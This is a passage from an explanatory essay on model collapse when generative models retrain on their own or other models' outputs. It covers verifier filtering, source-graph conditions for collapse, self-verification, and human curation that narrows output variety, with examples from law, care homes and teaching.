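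The manager in the example is right that the average lies between 6 and 12 days, and each accepted duration is plausible, so someone who inspected them one by one would probably find nothing wrong. The firms would need to time real cases again to discover the error.

### Handwritten digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues tested their theory on models that generate images and text. They first trained an image model on only 500 photographs of handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, a second model scored the generated digits for realism, and the image model then trained on the highest-scoring 10% for each digit.

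Image quality improved quickly and then levelled off. The best model reached an FID of 21.2, where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a model trained on all 60,000 real images. The images became much worse without the filter, and with weaker verifiers the gains stopped early or reversed. The researchers suspect that the filter rejected too many harder-to-draw digits, which would reduce variety.

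In the other test, researchers used an eighth of a training set to teach a small language model to summarize news articles. The model then wrote summaries for the whole set, and the researchers retrained it on the eighth that shared the most words with the reference summaries. Over 15 rounds, the model improved and then levelled off. Without the filter, its score fluctuated around the starting point, so unfiltered retraining did little harm in this case.

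Both verifiers used far more human work than the models they checked. The strongest digit verifier had trained on 60,000 real images, 120 times as many as the image model. The summary filter used a reference summary for every article, including the seven-eighths that the language model had not trained on. The models therefore learned from this extra human data, but through yes-or-no decisions instead of examples to copy.

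Having experts judge examples instead of writing them can still save a lot of work. *Beyond Model Collapse* starts from the observation that it is easier, for both people and machines, to tell good examples from bad than to produce good ones. A lawyer who could draft one clause in an hour might judge dozens in the same time. But the lawyer has to be able to recognize a bad clause, which may be harder for people who no longer draft clauses themselves.

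### Learning from other models

Most developers also use data from models they don't control. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a diagram with an arrow from each source to every model that learns from it. A source is stable if it never learns from anything else. It may be a source of real data or a model that its developers have stopped updating.

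They show that a model collapses in two situations:

- no chain of arrows leads to it from a stable source;
- it learns, directly or through other models, from a model that is cut off in this way.

Collapse here means that the model's error grows without limit compared with that of a model trained on the same amount of real data. The proofs cover linear regression and, for very large samples, a broader class of statistical methods. They assume that each source keeps supplying at least a fixed share of a model's data and that the amount of data per round doesn't grow too quickly.

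Suppose a hospital trains its model on its own doctors' notes and on synthetic notes from a vendor. The vendor's model and two others learn only from each other. The hospital's model will eventually collapse even if 90% of its notes are real, so the hospital could not detect the danger by counting its real notes.

This may take a long time. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' regression, replacing the data in every generation raises the squared error from c in the first generation to 100c in the hundredth. If 10% of a new model's data comes from the hundredth-generation model, the new model inherits a tenth of that model's deviation from the truth. This is a hundredth of the squared error, so it adds only about c. With half its data from that source, the added error would be about 25c.

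In another of Wu and colleagues' examples, a fixed teacher model supplies data to several students, and none of them collapses. If the teacher then starts learning from just one of its students, all the models collapse, including a student that also receives real data. A developer who uses model output to train other models therefore has good reason to keep the teacher fixed or update it only with real data.

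These results concern unfiltered data. AlphaGo Zero would appear on Wu and colleagues' diagram as a single model learning from itself, which should collapse. But the diagram omits the rules of Go, which let the program check after every game whether it had won.

A model might also verify its own outputs. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, keeping only the outputs in which a model has high confidence can prevent collapse, even when all the training data is synthetic and there is no outside check.

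This could help remove occasional nonsense before it spreads, but it is less likely to correct a mistake the model makes confidently. The invented law firm's third model, for example, would have given the old limit on switching fees with high confidence. Confidence can also favour common cases over rare ones. A filter based on the confidence of He and colleagues' last X-ray model would probably have kept its repetitive reports and discarded a correct report of an unusual fracture.

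### Fields where people set the standard

Software can check some answers in law, care and teaching, much as it can score a game or test a program. It can confirm that a cited case exists, count falls in a care home, or mark a multiplication test. But these checks leave out much of what people want from the work. For example, a care home could prevent nearly all falls by keeping residents in their chairs, but few families would consider that good care.

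People can judge the rest, and a model can learn from their choices, but this can make its outputs less varied. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when users repeatedly choose their favourite from several outputs and the next model trains only on the favourites. The average rating rises to the highest level that the first model could reach, and lower-rated outputs disappear. Mixing in real data at every round keeps the model close to the original distribution.

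A small majority can be enough to eliminate an alternative. Suppose a model explains fractions with pictures half the time and with rules the other half, and teachers' ratings favour pictures by 51 to 49. In the simplest version of Ferbach and colleagues' model, each round multiplies the ratio of the two methods by 51/49. After 100 rounds the ratio is

(51/49)^100 ≈ 55,

so about 98% of the explanations use pictures. Pupils who learn better from rules would hardly ever see one.

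If the ratings had been 49 to 51, rules would have taken over instead. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) extend the analysis to people who disagree with each other. They prove that without a fixed source of reference data, small changes in preferences can produce very different models. One of their stability guarantees requires the share of reference data to exceed 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of outputs people choose from. With four outputs, the share must exceed 75%. A smaller share may be enough in practice, but this guarantee doesn't cover it.

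Fixed reference data can become outdated in these fields because people revise the standard. A winning position in Go will still be winning in ten years, but when the EU's ban on switching fees takes effect, a contract clause that was correct the day before becomes wrong. In the earlier example, this would be like the true average moving from 10 days to 12 while the manager kept accepting durations around 9. More rounds of checking would only make the model more consistent with the old answer.

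Judges also help to determine what the law means. When a court decides for the first time whether a clause is unfair, its decision helps to settle what counts as unfair. A model may predict the ruling well, but later cases can test its predictions only while judges continue to decide cases on their merits. If judges copied the predictions, the model would appear more accurate without necessarily being fairer.

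This work may need fewer experts than the amount of routine practice suggests. A single statute or ruling can correct every contract model that incorporates it. Some of the necessary judgment also comes from people who aren't experts, such as care-home residents who can say whether they would rather risk a fall than stay in a chair. But someone has to notice that counting falls leaves out this preference, and then change the check. An inspector who visits and talks to residents is more likely to notice than one who sees only the monthly figures.
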